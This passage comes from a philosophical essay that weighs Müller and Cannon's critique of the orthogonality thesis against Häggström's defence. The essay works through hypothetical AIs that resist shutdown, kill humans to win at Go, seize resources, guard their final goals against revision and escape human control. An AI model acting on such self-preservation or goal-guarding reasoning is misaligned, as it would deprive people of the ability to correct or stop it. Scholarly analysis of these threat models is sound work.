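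Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on whether the goal is worth pursuing. Because the two premises use different meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

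One might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. Similarly, any bread goes with jam, and every sandwich contains bread, but a tuna sandwich doesn't go with jam.

Müller and Cannon then try to use general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals, give some of them up and act accordingly. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and they see no reason why a superintelligent machine couldn't do the same. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to hold that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the new ones. Müller and Cannon object that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them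 and act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon are also unconvinced by the version of the argument that uses instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already better than any person at their games, but they threaten no one because they deal only with the board. Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that seeks more computing power and a secure electricity supply in order to play better. Müller and Cannon answer that such a computer has stepped outside the "frame" of chess and considered the wider situation, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a computer that can do this wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

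Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. It supposedly realises that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find this distinction arbitrary.

Their comparison between a foot soldier and a general makes the line look less arbitrary than they suggest. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps redefining the problem and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. But everything the general does serves the goal of winning the war. She considers a much wider range of means than the soldier does, but she doesn't ask whether the war is just. A system could therefore have the breadth needed to escape human control and still keep a fixed final goal.

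Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection can't improve an agent's goals. But then people who warn of extinction would have to admit that it is bad only by their own standards. The second is that a machine might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that this assumption would need a separate defence, and that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

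### Häggström's defence

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he answers Müller and Cannon by going through their four options.

**Agents can't reflect on their goals.** Häggström rejects this option, because a superintelligent agent can by definition do any thinking that people can do.

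**Superintelligent agents can reflect but wouldn't.** A superintelligent agent would often reflect on its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question and may depend on how people design it. Human experience suggests that stepping back from one's life occasionally is useful.

**They would never revise their goals.** Häggström defends this option, with exceptions. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

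A paperclip-maximizing machine would change its goal if that produced more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden. The machine therefore obeys.

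**They would revise their goals but not act on them.** Häggström rejects this option because, in AI theory, a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. Defining goals by behaviour in this way rules out weakness of will. A doctoral student who does crosswords instead of finishing her dissertation would not have the goal of finishing it.

Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a statement and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the statement is false when the killing doesn't change the number of wins, and the program would be right to reject it. Similarly, more intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. On this view, the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary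 separates statements that are true by the program's standard from those that are false.

One could instead define "negative utility" independently of the program's goal, for example as a decrease in the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The program could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility, but Häggström expects it to answer, in effect, that it cares about Go.

He admits that this defence would fail if three controversial claims were all true: that an objective morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that any agent that did would act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even then, people might not be safe, because if objective morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent machine might turn everyone into matter that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do.

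The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its real final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending.

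The argument is circular in the same way as an admirer's excuse for Kasparov's loss that attributes a different goal to him afterwards. If any change of goal proves that the agent had a different goal all along, then no observation could show that a superintelligent agent had revised its final goal. Häggström's argument about the machine's standard for comparing goals is better because it explains why a particular kind of agent would resist change. But it applies only to agents that judge everything by one fixed goal, and it is an empirical question whether advanced AI systems will do that.

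Häggström thinks that uncertainty about the Moral Realism Tall Order lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but not to zero, so the conclusion that AI poses a risk still holds. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

Häggström's defence removes the equivocation that Müller and Cannon found, but using instrumental intelligence throughout also changes what evidence the singularity claim needs. He writes that a high level of instrumental intelligence is just what the paperclip maximiser needs, because such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. That is true by definition, as is "more intelligent agents get their way". The singularity claim still needs evidence that people are likely to build a machine with so much of this ability, including the ability to achieve its goals when people try to stop it. Better scores in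 mathematics or reasoning support this only with a further premise about what those capacities enable a machine to do.

### Two distinctions that cross

The distinction between general and instrumental intelligence differs from the one between capacities and outputs, because each type of intelligence has some definitions based on capacities and others based on outputs.

| | Capacity-based | Output-based |
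|---|---|---|
| General | A collection of cognitive abilities at or above human level (Häggström) | Far better cognitive performance than people in nearly every domain (Bostrom) |
| Instrumental | "the capacity for instrumental reasoning" (Bostrom) | The ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) |

Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's phrase about instrumental reasoning and say that it fits Legg and Hutter's definition. But a system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A chess player who needs a week to find the best move has an excellent capacity for instrumental reasoning, but she will lose timed games. A big enough lookup table could win those games without reasoning.

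The choice of meaning affects both premises. If intelligence is a capacity for reasoning about means, the orthogonality thesis is a substantial claim, which Bostrom supports by pointing out that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. In Legg and Hutter's formal framework, the thesis is close to a stipulation, because the environment sets the goal and an agent's score can't depend on which goals it would choose for itself. The singularity claim also depends on the meaning. A machine that can achieve its goals in nearly all environments, including those in which people resist, is out of human control almost by definition. A machine that only reasons well about means may or may not be. Someone who uses "instrumental intelligence" in both premises could therefore still equivocate, by defending the orthogonality thesis for reasoning and the singularity claim for success.

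### "It is not really intelligent"

The reverse mistake is to argue that a machine is not really intelligent, so it can't do much. People who say this usually mean that the machine lacks understanding, consciousness or some other inner capacity, but their conclusion is about its outputs. In 1997, a chess fan could have correctly said that Deep Blue did not understand chess as Kasparov did, and concluded from this that Kasparov would win their match, which Deep Blue won.

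Yudkowsky objects to this kind of reasoning because a machine's effects need not depend on whether it deserves to be called intelligent. In his debate with Hanson, he based his forecasts on optimisation power, which a system can have regardless of what goes on inside it. Bostrom similarly leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious or have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He considers the question irrelevant to his main concern, which is what would cause such a machine to exist and what would follow.

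The test for equivocation works here too. If "intelligent" refers to an inner capacity throughout, the argument needs the premise that nothing can do the task without that capacity. This premise is sometimes reasonable. For instance, a model that can't store new memories will probably have trouble with a job that lasts for weeks. But people have often been wrong about what a task requires, as they were about chess.

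Müller and Cannon suggest such a premise when they say that superhuman skill at achieving goals would seem to require an understanding of the world, including other agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections. They still grant that a machine could be superintelligent in the instrumental sense alone, and that highly capable instrumental AI, even without general intelligence, could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.
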